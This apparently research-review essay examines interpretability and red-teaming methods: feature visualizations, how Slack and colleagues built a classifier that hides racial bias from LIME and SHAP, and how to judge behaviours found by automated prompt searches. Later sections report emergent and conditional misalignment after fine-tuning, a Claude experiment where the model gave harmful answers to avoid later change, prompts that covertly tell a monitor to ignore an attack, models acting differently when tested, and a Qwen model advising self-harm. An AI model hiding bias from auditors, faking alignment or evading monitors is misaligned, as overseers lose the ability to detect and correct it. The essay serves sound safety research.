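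$$f(x) = 0.99\,x_1 + 0.01\,(1 - x_2), \qquad g(x) = 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,(1 - x_2)$$

The units $f$ and $g$ both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colors are reversed, so their visualizations are identical. But on an all-white image, $f$ is 0.99 and $g$ is 0.01. Someone who has seen only the visualizations has no better guess than 0.5 for either unit, which is off by 0.49 in both cases.

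The theorem extends this to any rule for interpreting visualizations. If a unit's activation lies between 0 and 1, a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because some other network has the same maximum and minimum but behaves differently in between. Knowing that the function never decreases doesn't reduce the guaranteed error, and knowing that it is convex could at best reduce it from half the range to a quarter.

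This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units like $f$ and $g$. In earlier experiments, people who saw a unit's visualizations could tell better than chance which of two photographs activated it strongly. The theorem allows this because it only rules out a guarantee of success.

Simpler units may be safer. Across 84 units, people tended to find a unit easier to interpret when the search's first steps followed a straighter path (correlation −0.36 between the turning angle and interpretability). But a measure of straightness over the whole path showed no relationship with interpretability.

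The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows only the extremes. Inputs with intermediate activations, such as the weaker prompts on Thompson and colleagues' curves, provide further information. Making the maximum more realistic does not add information, and the same argument applies to the photographs that activate a unit most.

### Starting from a photograph

The main later test of the path check is *Feature Accentuation* (2024), whose method exaggerates a feature in an existing photograph $x_0$. The search maximizes

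$$f(x) - \lambda\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert$$

where $h$ is the set of activations in an early layer of the target model. Before each comparison, it applies the same random crop and noise to both images.

These images passed the check. On average, the internal activations they produced were more similar to those from photographs of the class than the photographs' activations were to one another. With $\lambda = 0$, the images became more like conventional visualizations. With a very large $\lambda$, the similarity in activations stayed high in early layers but fell in later ones.

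So optimized images don't have to take an unnatural path. But passing the check is weaker evidence that these images explain the model, because the penalty directly preserves some of the activations the check compares. Agreement above the level of real photographs may also mean the images are exaggerated stereotypes of their class.

One example in the paper shows how such an image can still mislead. The search started from a photograph of an iguana and maximized "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph suppressed most. It gave the iguana features of a school bus, although the model had found nothing like a bus in the original. The paper addresses this by showing the changes only in areas that an attribution method marks as important in the original photograph. However, many attribution methods rely on unrealistic inputs.

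### Hiding a biased classifier

An attribution method divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, do this by altering the input many times and recording how the model's output changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and SHAP replaces some fields of a record with values from other records. Changing fields separately breaks the relationships between them, so the altered inputs can be unrealistic even though neither method searches for a high score.

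Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this with a classifier that switches between two behaviors, as the donut circuit does:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On real records, Slack and colleagues' classifier uses $f$, which decides purely by a sensitive field such as race. On altered records, it uses $\psi$, which decides by an innocuous field. They trained a separate, standard classifier on real and altered records to tell the two apart. LIME's altered records are easy to detect because LIME adds random noise to every field, so a yes-or-no field might come out as 0.7.

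They tested three datasets: the criminal histories of 6,172 defendants in Florida (COMPAS), crime statistics for 1,994 communities, and 1,000 German loan applications. The sensitive field was race in the first two and gender in the third. The attack succeeded when the innocuous field replaced the sensitive one as the most important.

| Dataset | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP | Predictions that still match $f$ (SHAP version) |
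|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built against LIME matched $f$ on every test record, so it hid the bias without reducing it. The attack on SHAP always succeeded on the crime data, but a quarter of the classifier's predictions on real records no longer matched $f$ because the detector mistook those records for altered ones.

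The attack depends on the detector's accuracy. Fooling LIME required a fairly accurate detector, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.8, but above that the bias disappeared almost entirely from LIME's explanations. SHAP's explanations began to change at an F1 score of about 0.45 and changed more gradually.

### Attribution on realistic records

These explanations can also be wrong when nobody intends to deceive. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested this with simulated records of 20 fields. In a normal record, every field is a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five fields reflect the opposite value, so a correct explanation of why the record is an outlier gives those five the most credit.

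They trained an outlier detector that made no mistakes, then explained its decisions with ordinary SHAP. A quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. SHAP had mixed fields from records with different switch settings, which created new outliers.

The remedy of Frye and colleagues changes what SHAP does with missing fields. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which credits field $i$ with its average contribution when fields become known one at a time:

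$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of fields and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the fields in $S$ are known. Marginal SHAP, which many papers call interventional, fills in the other fields from random records, whether or not they fit the known ones. Conditional SHAP, the version that Frye and colleagues recommend, fills them in only with values that plausibly occur alongside the known ones:

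$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x') \,\big|\, x'_S = x_S\big]$$

where $\bar S$ contains the unknown fields.

A simple case shows how they differ. Suppose records contain a person's title (Mr or Ms) and sex, which always match. Each is coded as 1 or −1, and both codes are equally common. The model's output is just the title, and it never reads the sex. For a record where both are 1, the values are:

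| Known fields | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Title | 1 | 1 |
| Sex | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for title** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Credit for sex** | 0 | 0.5 |

Marginal SHAP gives sex no credit, although the model treats men and women completely differently. This is partly because it tests the model on records with the title "Mr" and the sex "female", a combination that never occurs. A model that read only sex would match this model's predictions on every real record, but marginal SHAP would give sex all the credit and title none. Conditional SHAP gives both models the same explanation, because it depends only on how a model behaves on real records.

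Frye and colleagues found the same pattern in census data. They fine-tuned a network that predicts income to reduce its dependence on sex, and its predictions matched the original network's for 98.5% of the data. Marginal SHAP gave sex a value of zero in the fine-tuned network, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks.

### True to the model or true to the data

Conditional SHAP can credit fields that are not inputs to the model, which many critics regard as a fault. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP credited body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with fields that were.

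Chen and colleagues argue that the right version of SHAP depends on the question. For loan applications, they ranked the fields for each applicant and set the highest-ranked ones to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they used marginal SHAP's rankings than when they used the other version's. However, this test favors marginal SHAP because both change fields separately, and an applicant usually can't change one fact and keep everything else the same.

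They also simulated patients' response to a drug as the sum of the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000. Conditional rankings recovered more of the true genes, because the fitted model used some genes from a correlated group and left out others. Another solution was to fit a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and then use marginal SHAP.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) replies to the critics that trained models nearly always use every available field a little, so fields with no effect are rare outside contrived examples. It adds that a model's output can't be interpreted when the input describes an impossible state. The first point is weaker because developers often leave out race or sex deliberately, and whether the model still depends on them indirectly is then a practical question.

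*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that replaces fields as marginal SHAP does but ignores combinations far from the data. This method resists the kind of manipulation Slack and colleagues demonstrated, but it identifies causes less accurately. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead splits the credit in a way meant to unify the two versions.

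Conditional SHAP also has practical drawbacks. Twenty fields have more than a million subsets, and the method must estimate which values of the missing fields are plausible for each one. Frye and colleagues train another model to do this, and its errors can carry over into the explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two correlated fields have equal effects, even conditional SHAP can rank them in opposite orders for equally good models.

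Neither version shows what would happen if someone changed a fact in the world. *FADO* (2026) points out that each can answer its own question faithfully without answering this one. For instance, if a higher income leads to larger savings, the effect of raising someone's income includes the effect of the extra savings.

Many users get the marginal version without choosing it, because it is the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation (*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, 2026). The choice may matter less to people making decisions than the debate suggests. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version made reviewers more accurate than they were without an explanation, but explanations made them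 more confident. The study did not include versions that need a generative model, which were too slow for the fraud systems it considered.

### Counterfactuals that are adversarial examples

A search for a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier's decision can return an adversarial example instead. *Feature Accentuation* describes how earlier searches starting from a photograph failed with ordinary classifiers. Unconstrained searches spread dreamlike shapes over the whole image, while searches constrained to stay close to the photograph made invisible changes, as in a standard adversarial attack.

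Penalizing the squared pixel distance from the original image encourages invisible changes. In a standard ImageNet image, changing all 150,528 values by 0.01 gives a penalty of about 15. Changing a patch of 50 by 50 pixels by 0.5 affects only 7,500 values but gives a penalty of 1,875.

*Feature Accentuation* measured distance in an early layer instead, which produced visible changes without a generator. The paper suggests this works because the layer's edge detectors amplify faint patterns, so those patterns incur a larger penalty. Distortions returned when the search used a late layer.

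Other researchers got convincing counterfactuals from classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. These counterfactuals can explain the robust classifier, but the original classifier, which lacked this training, may rely on different patterns.

False counterfactuals are harder to spot in a table, because every change is readable. Suppose a court used Slack and colleagues' classifier, which decides purely by race on real records and uses an innocuous rule on records that don't look real. A search might reduce a defendant's number of prior offenses until the record no longer looked real, and the innocuous rule might then reverse the decision. The explanation would be that fewer prior offenses would have helped, although having fewer would not help any real defendant.

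One way to check an explanation is to find real records that already contain the proposed change and see whether the model responds to them as the explanation predicts. Augustin and colleagues did this with CLIP, confirming on real photographs that it mistakes stone arch bridges for steel ones.

### Details that the target model ignores

A realism constraint can also put things in an image that have nothing to do with the target model. Divide an image into a part $a$, which affects the score, and a part $b$, which doesn't. With a penalty based on a probability model $p$, the search maximizes

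$$f(a) + \lambda \log p(a, b)$$

The score is the same for every $b$, so the search picks whichever $b$ is most likely alongside $a$ under the probability model. A generator has a similar effect, because it fills in whatever usually accompanies $a$ in its training data. Everything in $b$ therefore comes from the data and not from the target model.

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network trained on photographs in which every cow is on grass. A visualization of the unit might then show a realistic cow in a field. A viewer would conclude that the unit detects cows, and the image would pass the path check because it activates the network much as a real photograph of a cow does. The same problem occurs when a conditional explanation assigns credit to sex although the model uses only the title.

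Görgün and colleagues consider it a key drawback of generators that nobody can tell which parts of the image come from the target network. Their own method, VITAL, carries a similar risk, because its relevance weights keep out background such as grass only if they are accurate.

A generator may add a cow to an image optimized for a unit that responds to grass. This is harder to notice in more realistic images, because the cow looks as convincing as the grass. A simple test is to edit one element at a time and measure the activation again. If removing the cow leaves the activation unchanged and removing the grass eliminates it, the unit responds to grass. Repeating the search with a different generator can also help, but two generators trained on similar photographs may both add a cow.

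### Cues that the constraint removes

A constraint can also hide something the target model does use. Classifiers can rely on non-robust cues, which are patterns in real images that help predict the label but can be destroyed by a tiny change. Suppose one hospital's X-ray machine leaves a fine-grained pattern in its images, and the hospital also treats most of the severe cases. A classifier might use the pattern to predict severe illness. If the constraint suppresses fine detail, the search could return a convincing picture of diseased lungs without the pattern, and the researcher would conclude that the classifier had learned to recognize severe illness from the lungs.

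The hospital's faint pattern looks much like the meaningless noise that an unconstrained search produces, but it affects the model's predictions on real X-rays because some of them have it and others don't. By contrast, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) explain in *Predicting is not Understanding* that a model's sensitivity to a direction that points away from the data doesn't affect its predictions on natural inputs. A filter based on what looks plausible to people removes both the pattern and the noise.

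Expectations about what evidence a good model should use are also a poor guide to what a model does use. Teney and colleagues trained several models to answer questions about images and made them rely on different evidence. Three of them gave the same answers on most images but used different parts of the picture, so accuracy alone would not have revealed which parts each one used.

*Feature Accentuation* acknowledges that its penalty may keep images too close to the original to reveal a spurious cue. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their fixed spectrum. Looser constraints can therefore be better for finding such cues, even if most of the results are noise.

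Researchers can then separate useful cues from noise by removing a pattern from real photographs. If accuracy falls, the model was using that pattern. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) applies this test to the well-known claim that image networks depend mainly on texture. Many drew that conclusion from earlier experiments that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks usually named the texture, while people usually named the shape.

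The paper argues that a model's choice between conflicting cues may not show what it relies on in natural images, so it measures how much accuracy falls when texture, shape or color is suppressed. This tests reliance more directly, but suppression also produces images that no camera would take. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the strangeness of the edited image, which is why removing the same cue in several ways is useful.

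### When a shortcut is a finding

Not every unexpected solution is an artifact. In ContextBench's story about a healthcare plan, the search made "rash" more likely than "sound" by mentioning shingles, which changed the meaning of "rash" from hasty to a skin condition. In another story, the search made "injured" more likely than "triumphant" in a sensible way, by saying that a hiker had checked the weather but "chose unsuitable gear".

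The score was only the difference between the logits of two words, so the shingles sentence doesn't show that the model had become more likely to predict criticism of the plan. One way to check is to measure the probabilities of "reckless" and "hasty" as well, which should also rise if it had. If only "rash" becomes more likely, the cause is probably the word's medical meaning.

This could still be a finding, since it would suggest that mentioning a skin disease makes the model more likely to write "rash" even where the word means "reckless". The next step would be to replace the nonsense with an ordinary sentence, such as one saying that the politician had recently recovered from shingles. If the effect remained, the model would have a real weakness in handling words with two meanings. Otherwise, the effect would depend on a string of words that nobody would write.

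Graham and colleagues make a similar point about model features. If a feature that supposedly represents a concept responds strongly to particular words regardless of their meaning, a prompt that exploits those words reveals something true about the feature. But inserting the target word into a story mostly shows that a word is more likely to appear in a text that has already used it.

Graham and colleagues first filter with the cross-entropy limits, then read the outputs to separate informative shortcuts from artifacts. This judgment depends on what the reader expects, so a real but unfamiliar pattern could be mistaken for an artifact. In their hidden-trigger tasks, some shortcuts worked by switching the model to a different task. Real jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, use the same strategy, so discarding every unintended solution would discard these too.

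## Which conclusions require a realistic input

A search shows that one input produced one response. Any further conclusion depends on additional premises, and researchers often leave these unstated.

Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, a catalog of strange behavior that automated searches found in six open-weight models, include a fairly harmless example. A prompt asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in English, whether it would be right to throw one person off an overcrowded lifeboat to save the others, and the model answered in Russian. Warning users that the model may unexpectedly answer them in Russian requires four premises:

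1. This prompt makes the model answer in Russian.
2. The prompt stands for a class of prompts, such as English questions about moral dilemmas.
3. People send prompts of that class to the deployed model.
4. When the model answers those prompts in Russian, the cause is the same.

### Testing the premises

The easiest conclusion to test is that the prompt produces the behavior, but one transcript isn't enough. Language models choose words partly at random, so a search that tries thousands of prompts may return a fluke. Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many more responses and found that some behaviors appeared 1% of the time and others consistently. The judge can also be wrong. Their first automated judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful, and they warn that searches often exploit such errors. People reviewed what the search had found, and a language model revised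 the judge's criteria until its verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'.

The class is harder to establish, because every prompt belongs to many classes. The lifeboat prompt is in English and concerns a moral dilemma, but it also mentions utilitarianism, uses bullet points and has tags labeled "scenario" and "task". Any of these features might trigger the switch to Russian. To find out which, a researcher could ask the lifeboat question in a plain sentence, then put a question about cooking inside the same tags. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes preliminary work that varies one feature of a prompt at a time at Transluce, the nonprofit lab behind *WeirdChat*. Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into more than 1,300 patterns, but they don't yet know why the model switches to Russian.

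Finding out whether people send such prompts requires data about how they use the model, or at least a good imitation of its users, because no experiment on the model can show this. Transluce, for example, used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make simulated users more realistic in an evaluation of how chatbots treat people in mental health crises.

Researchers can test for a shared cause by checking whether optimized and ordinary inputs activate the model in similar ways, by pasting the suspected cause into a real photograph, or by running the same prompts on a model that lacks the suspected cause.

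### What five claims need

All five claims below require that the input really produces the behavior. They differ in which of the other premises they need.

| Claim | Must the input stand for a class? | Must the class occur in the setting? | Must the cause be the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad output exists | No | No | No |
| An attacker can obtain it | No | No, but the attacker must be able to submit the input | No |
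| A mechanism works in a certain way | Yes | Only if the claim is about ordinary inputs | Yes |
| The model has a disposition | Yes | It must be able to arise without an attacker | Yes |
| The behavior occurs at some rate | Yes, unless someone samples the setting directly | Yes, with a known probability | Only when applying a rate from one setting to another |

The claim that a bad output exists is weak, but it can refute a guarantee that a model never does something, and it can serve as a warning. Anthropic calls misbehavior by AI agents in its own experiments "early warning signs" and makes clear that these were not real-world incidents.

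### Attackers choose their inputs

How rarely an input occurs in ordinary use doesn't matter to security researchers, because attackers choose their prompts deliberately, and a string nobody would type by chance becomes common once someone posts it online. Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for a real attack on a malware detector. One is that the input looks plausible to a person, but none concerns how often it occurs.

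Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a related distinction between security vulnerabilities and "behavioral flaws". A security vulnerability must be reproducible, give malicious users real help in causing near-term harm, and have a feasible technical fix. This category includes the most severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks that work for almost any request. Most other problems with a model's behavior are classed as behavioral flaws.

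The attacker must still be able to submit the input. An attack that adjusts embeddings directly can't work through a chat window, which accepts only text. If the developer blocks prompts with high perplexity, gibberish that works in the lab won't reach the model either. In that case an attack needs a realistic input, but only because of the filter.

### Telling two models apart

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) give a scientific reason to use unrealistic inputs. They wanted to know which image classifiers work most like human vision. Two accurate classifiers agree on nearly all ordinary images, so those images can't show which one is more like human vision.

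One example is a classifier that separates pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could therefore learn to recognize the camera and still give the same answers as people. Only images outside the training distribution would reveal the difference.

Golan and colleagues search for an image that one model labels a 7 and another labels a 3. For models $A$ and $B$, the search maximizes

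$$c(x) = \min\big\{\,p_A(7\mid x),\;\; 1-p_A(3\mid x),\;\; p_B(3\mid x),\;\; 1-p_B(7\mid x)\,\big\}$$

where $p_A(7 \mid x)$ is model $A$'s probability that image $x$ contains a 7. Each digit has its own probability because a person might see two digits in an image, or none. If $A$ gives 0.90 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, and $B$ gives 0.10 and 0.80, the score is 0.80. If $B$ instead agreed with $A$, the score would be 0.05.

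The study compared nine models of handwritten digits. For each pair of models, it ran searches for all 90 ordered pairs of different digits, starting each search from random noise. People then viewed hundreds of the images that scored at least 0.75.

When both models had learned only to map images to labels, the images were usually unrecognizable to people, so both models were wrong. Training one of these networks on extra images without digits didn't prevent this. When one model had instead learned what images of each digit look like, the image almost always showed a readable digit that matched that model's answer. Of the nine models, one of this second kind predicted people's judgments best, though none predicted them fully.

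This test works even if the images never occur anywhere else, because the two models disagree about each image and at least one must be wrong, whatever a person says about it. The method can also produce ordinary images. If two models differed mainly on ordinary digits, the search would move toward those.

The result is harder to apply to ordinary images. Melamed and colleagues proved that a network's response to directions missing from the data can depend on its random starting weights. Two networks might disagree about static for this reason alone and still recognize a handwritten 7 in the same way. Controversial images can rule out a network as a full model of human vision, but using them to explain how it recognizes real digits requires further evidence that the same mechanism is at work in both cases.

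### Behavior that ordinary test prompts miss

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that common remedies can hide this problem from standard tests without removing it.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. 20% were fish recipes that each contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. They then asked the model eight general questions, 100 times each, along with a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. The table shows three of the pairs.

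| General question | Misaligned answers | Version about fish or the sea | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Being bored on a road trip | 0% | Being bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Choosing historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner | 1.4% |

The effect was much larger in models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time with a system prompt to format its answer as a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues also took models trained only on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 helpful conversations. These models gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but the rate was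 about ten times as high with the Python format, at 0.41%.

Another remedy is to add an instruction that explains the behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the bad training examples, in the hope that the model will misbehave only when it receives that instruction. But harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also triggered misaligned answers. They had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, which supports the shared-cause premise by showing that the instruction alone doesn't produce the behavior.

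These results strongly support testing beyond a standard set of questions, but they give weaker support for using unrealistic inputs. A question about a boring fishing trip is unusual only compared with the test set, and people who write software often ask for Python strings. A search confined to realistic prompts could find these failures if it covered enough subjects. Dubiński and colleagues also knew where to look because they had chosen the training data.

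A model that gives no misaligned answers in 800 attempts across eight questions could still have a true average misalignment rate of almost 0.4% on those questions. The test also doesn't measure how the model answers questions about other topics, such as fishing trips.

### When a search can find almost anything

*Eliciting bad contexts*, a forum post, calls for a method that starts from a context in which a model behaves well and finds a related one in which it would behave badly. It gives the example of an experiment where Claude Opus gave harmful answers to avoid giving them once deployed. The post assumes that the model in some sense "knows" about the bad context and would describe it if it were honest. The method could be used, for example, to find actions that look innocent but covertly tell a monitoring model to ignore an attack.

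A commenter objects that a search can make any language model say nearly anything with enough optimization. The commenter says that controlling the embedding at a single position can determine about 124 tokens of output half the time. Searching over real tokens is less powerful but can still work. If the commenter is right, no model could meet a standard that forbids even one bad context, and finding such a context would not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

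The post partly addresses this. It says that models vulnerable to jailbreaks may always have contexts that produce bad outputs, even when the model is not misbehaving in any meaningful sense. It argues that the idea of a bad context that isn't a jailbreak still makes sense, though it is harder to define. The discussion below the post considers three possible definitions.

One proposal is to search only plausible inputs, such as those with low perplexity, which would exclude direct control of embeddings and most gibberish. But fluent prompts can also make a model say almost anything. One of Li and colleagues' investigators learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the desired response. That prompt is readable, but the response shows only that the model follows instructions.

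Another commenter doubts that models store a ready-made list of situations in which they would misbehave. In the Claude experiment, the model presumably had to reason before deciding what to do. The commenter suggests searching for a scenario that is believable to the model, leads it to reason as it would in a real situation, and ends in bad behavior. This rules out "repeat after me" prompts, which involve no such reasoning. As a possible counterexample, the commenter mentions research in which models described behaviors they had learned. This research suggests that some of this knowledge may be available without working through a scenario.

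The reply is that a reliable search would mostly need access to the model's internals, so the proposal calls for a different kind of search more than a narrower set of inputs. It is also hard to tell whether a model treats a scenario as real, and models that recognize a test may behave differently in it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that a believable test is possible in principle, because a model sees only text, and the text in a test can be as realistic as the text in real use. Writing such a test takes careful thought about what the situation would look like in real life.

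Even a believable description of a scenario may not be enough to show how a model would act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticize tests that ask a language model what it would do in a hypothetical scenario, because these tests don't assess AI agents, which can carry out the behavior. A model might say it would report a security flaw and then ignore one while working on real code.

The commenter who raised the original objection proposes looking at how long the bad behavior lasts. Any model might produce one bad sentence, but a model carrying out a plan to seize power would keep producing bad actions. The commenter concedes that this test might still include jailbreaks. The respondent agrees, because the definition covers only outputs, and a strong jailbreak could push a model without bad intentions into a long run of harmful behavior. The respondent's main concern is whether the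 model is likely to end up there "of its own accord" when nobody is attacking it.

None of these repairs is enough alone, but each rules out something the others allow. Persistent misbehavior in a coherent situation, elicited by a readable prompt, would be much better evidence of a disposition than one bad sentence elicited by gibberish, though it still wouldn't explain the behavior.

*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of a UK AI Security Institute team, separates attempts to find bad behavior from attempts to test theories of why LLMs might misbehave, and argues that testing theories requires a model of how the LLM makes decisions. For example, if an LLM lies because it expects developers to retrain it, removing any prospect of retraining should stop the lying. If the lying continues, the theory is probably wrong, however realistic the scenario was.

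### Adding up the probability of a class

Whether a model will end up misbehaving when nobody is attacking it is a question of probability, and the probability of a single prompt is almost useless for answering it. A twelve-token prompt at Thompson and colleagues' cutoff, a cross-entropy of 6, has a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-32}$. Even an average slice of the Pile, at 3.7, has a probability of only about $5 \times 10^{-20}$. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, write of models that receive billions of queries a day. If a model received a billion twelve-token prompts a day that followed the statistics of the Pile, a particular average one would come up about once in 50 million years. (Real users repeat themselves more than this, because many begin with the same greeting or request.)

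What matters is the total over all prompts that produce the behavior, weighted by how often each one does so:

$$\Pr(\text{behavior}) = \sum_x D(x)\,\Pr(\text{behavior} \mid x)$$

$D(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ in the setting of interest. Suppose one in a million of the prompts a model receives belongs to a certain class, and each prompt in that class produces the behavior 1% of the time. If the model receives a billion prompts a day, the class produces the behavior about ten times a day, even if nobody ever sends the particular prompt that a search found.

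If every prompt in a class had a cross-entropy of 3.7, the class would need about $2 \times 10^{13}$ prompts to have a total probability of one in a million. At a cross-entropy of 6, it would need about $2 \times 10^{25}$. Unusual prompts can therefore form a common class, but only if the class is enormous, so low cross-entropy is weak evidence that a class occurs.

Testing how much of the prompt can change without losing the behavior is more informative. Suppose a search returns a strange twelve-token prompt, and replacing its tokens one at a time shows that only the word "flower" matters. The class of prompts that produce the behavior is then every prompt containing that word. If "flower" makes up one in 100,000 tokens, it appears in about one twelve-token prompt in 8,000. If the behavior requires all twelve tokens in order, the class contains only that prompt, and the behavior will practically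 never occur by accident.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, contrast two ways to improve a model's worst behavior. Adversarial training finds a bad input and trains the model on it. Their alternative, low probability estimation, estimates the total probability of all bad inputs. The usual way to estimate this total is to draw prompts from $D$ and count the failures, but with a thousand prompts, a behavior that occurs once in ten billion looks the same as one that never occurs. *Low probability estimation in language models* gives the example of a "catastrophe detector" that checks whether an action proposed by a model would do large-scale harm. The aim is to estimate how often the detector would fire, even when it never fires in a sample.

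Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that red-teaming finds severe failures by moving toward prompts that cause them, so its results don't show how probable those prompts were. Their method, RareTrap, searches in stages and tracks what fraction of the original prompt distribution remains. For example, it might draw prompts, keep the 10% that produce the longest answers, and generate variants whose answers are at least as long as the shortest answer kept. After three such stages, the remaining prompts represent a thousandth of the original distribution. If half of them produce answers longer than the length of interest, the estimated probability of such an answer is 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000.

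Eshra and colleagues applied this method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But a fixed formula turns random points into the tokens of their prompts. The formula doesn't make neighboring words fit together, so even a precise estimate can be about unrealistic inputs. The estimates also changed substantially when a different language model supplied the tokens. The researchers say the results compare models under a common distribution and don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in use.

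### The propensity bound

Rare misbehavior is another obstacle because even the right prompt can seem harmless after a few tries. In 2025, Transluce introduced the propensity bound, a way to estimate a lower limit on a behavior's probability without waiting for the behavior to happen. The lab uses the bound to train investigator agents like those of Li and colleagues.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples responses from a modified version of the target model that shows the behavior more readily. The method then adjusts for how likely each response would have been under the original model.

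In a simplified version, every response from the modified model shows the behavior. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the modified model, then

$$\log \Pr(\text{behavior} \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The inequality holds because the average of a set of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of their average. Suppose the target model has only two bad responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.0003. The true chance of the behavior is 0.0004, so ordinary sampling would need 2,500 attempts on average to see it once. The bound depends on how the modified model divides its responses between the two:

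| How often the modified model gives each response | Lower bound on the chance of the behavior |
|---|---|
| 25% and 75%, the same proportions as the target model | 0.0004 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.00035 |
| Always the less likely one | 0.0001 |

The bound is never too high, but it can be too low if the modified model misses some forms of the behavior. During training, a prompt that raises the chance of the behavior from one in a million to one in 10,000 can earn a higher reward even though the target model has not yet produced it. The full method also accounts for how strongly a response shows the behavior.

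*Transluce*, a profile of the lab by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, reports that the investigators searched Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 and found previously unknown behaviors, including some cases in which models encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. In one case Schwettmann describes, the investigator wrote as an anxious and depressed user, and a Qwen model advised the user to cut themselves.

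This is much more worrying than a harmful answer to gibberish, because a person in distress might write something similar. But the bound covers only one of the two factors in the sum, the chance of the behavior given a prompt, and not how often people send such prompts. Schwettmann acknowledges that these techniques don't show how likely the situations are in real use, and suggests measuring behavior on real user data or building realistic simulated users.

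The bound also depends on the judge that decides what counts as the behavior, and on a modified model that misbehaves in roughly the same ways as the original. EleutherAI's *Reward hacking indicators* describes a related difficulty. How often a model cheats on programming tasks is hard to estimate accurately because a great many different texts count as cheating.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well a modified model can imitate the original's rare behavior. They sampled a billion short responses to 20 prompts from a small Qwen model and searched them for behaviors such as profanity or Chinese characters, which gave them many genuine examples for comparison. They then tested methods of building a sampler that often shows the target behavior, using 21 tasks where the original model showed it between once in 100,000 responses and once in ten.

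No method gave accurate results with little compute. Adding a system prompt or adjusting the model's activations took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Results from training on genuine examples kept improving and caught up with the other methods after about a million runs, but collecting the examples requires the sampling that these methods are meant to avoid.

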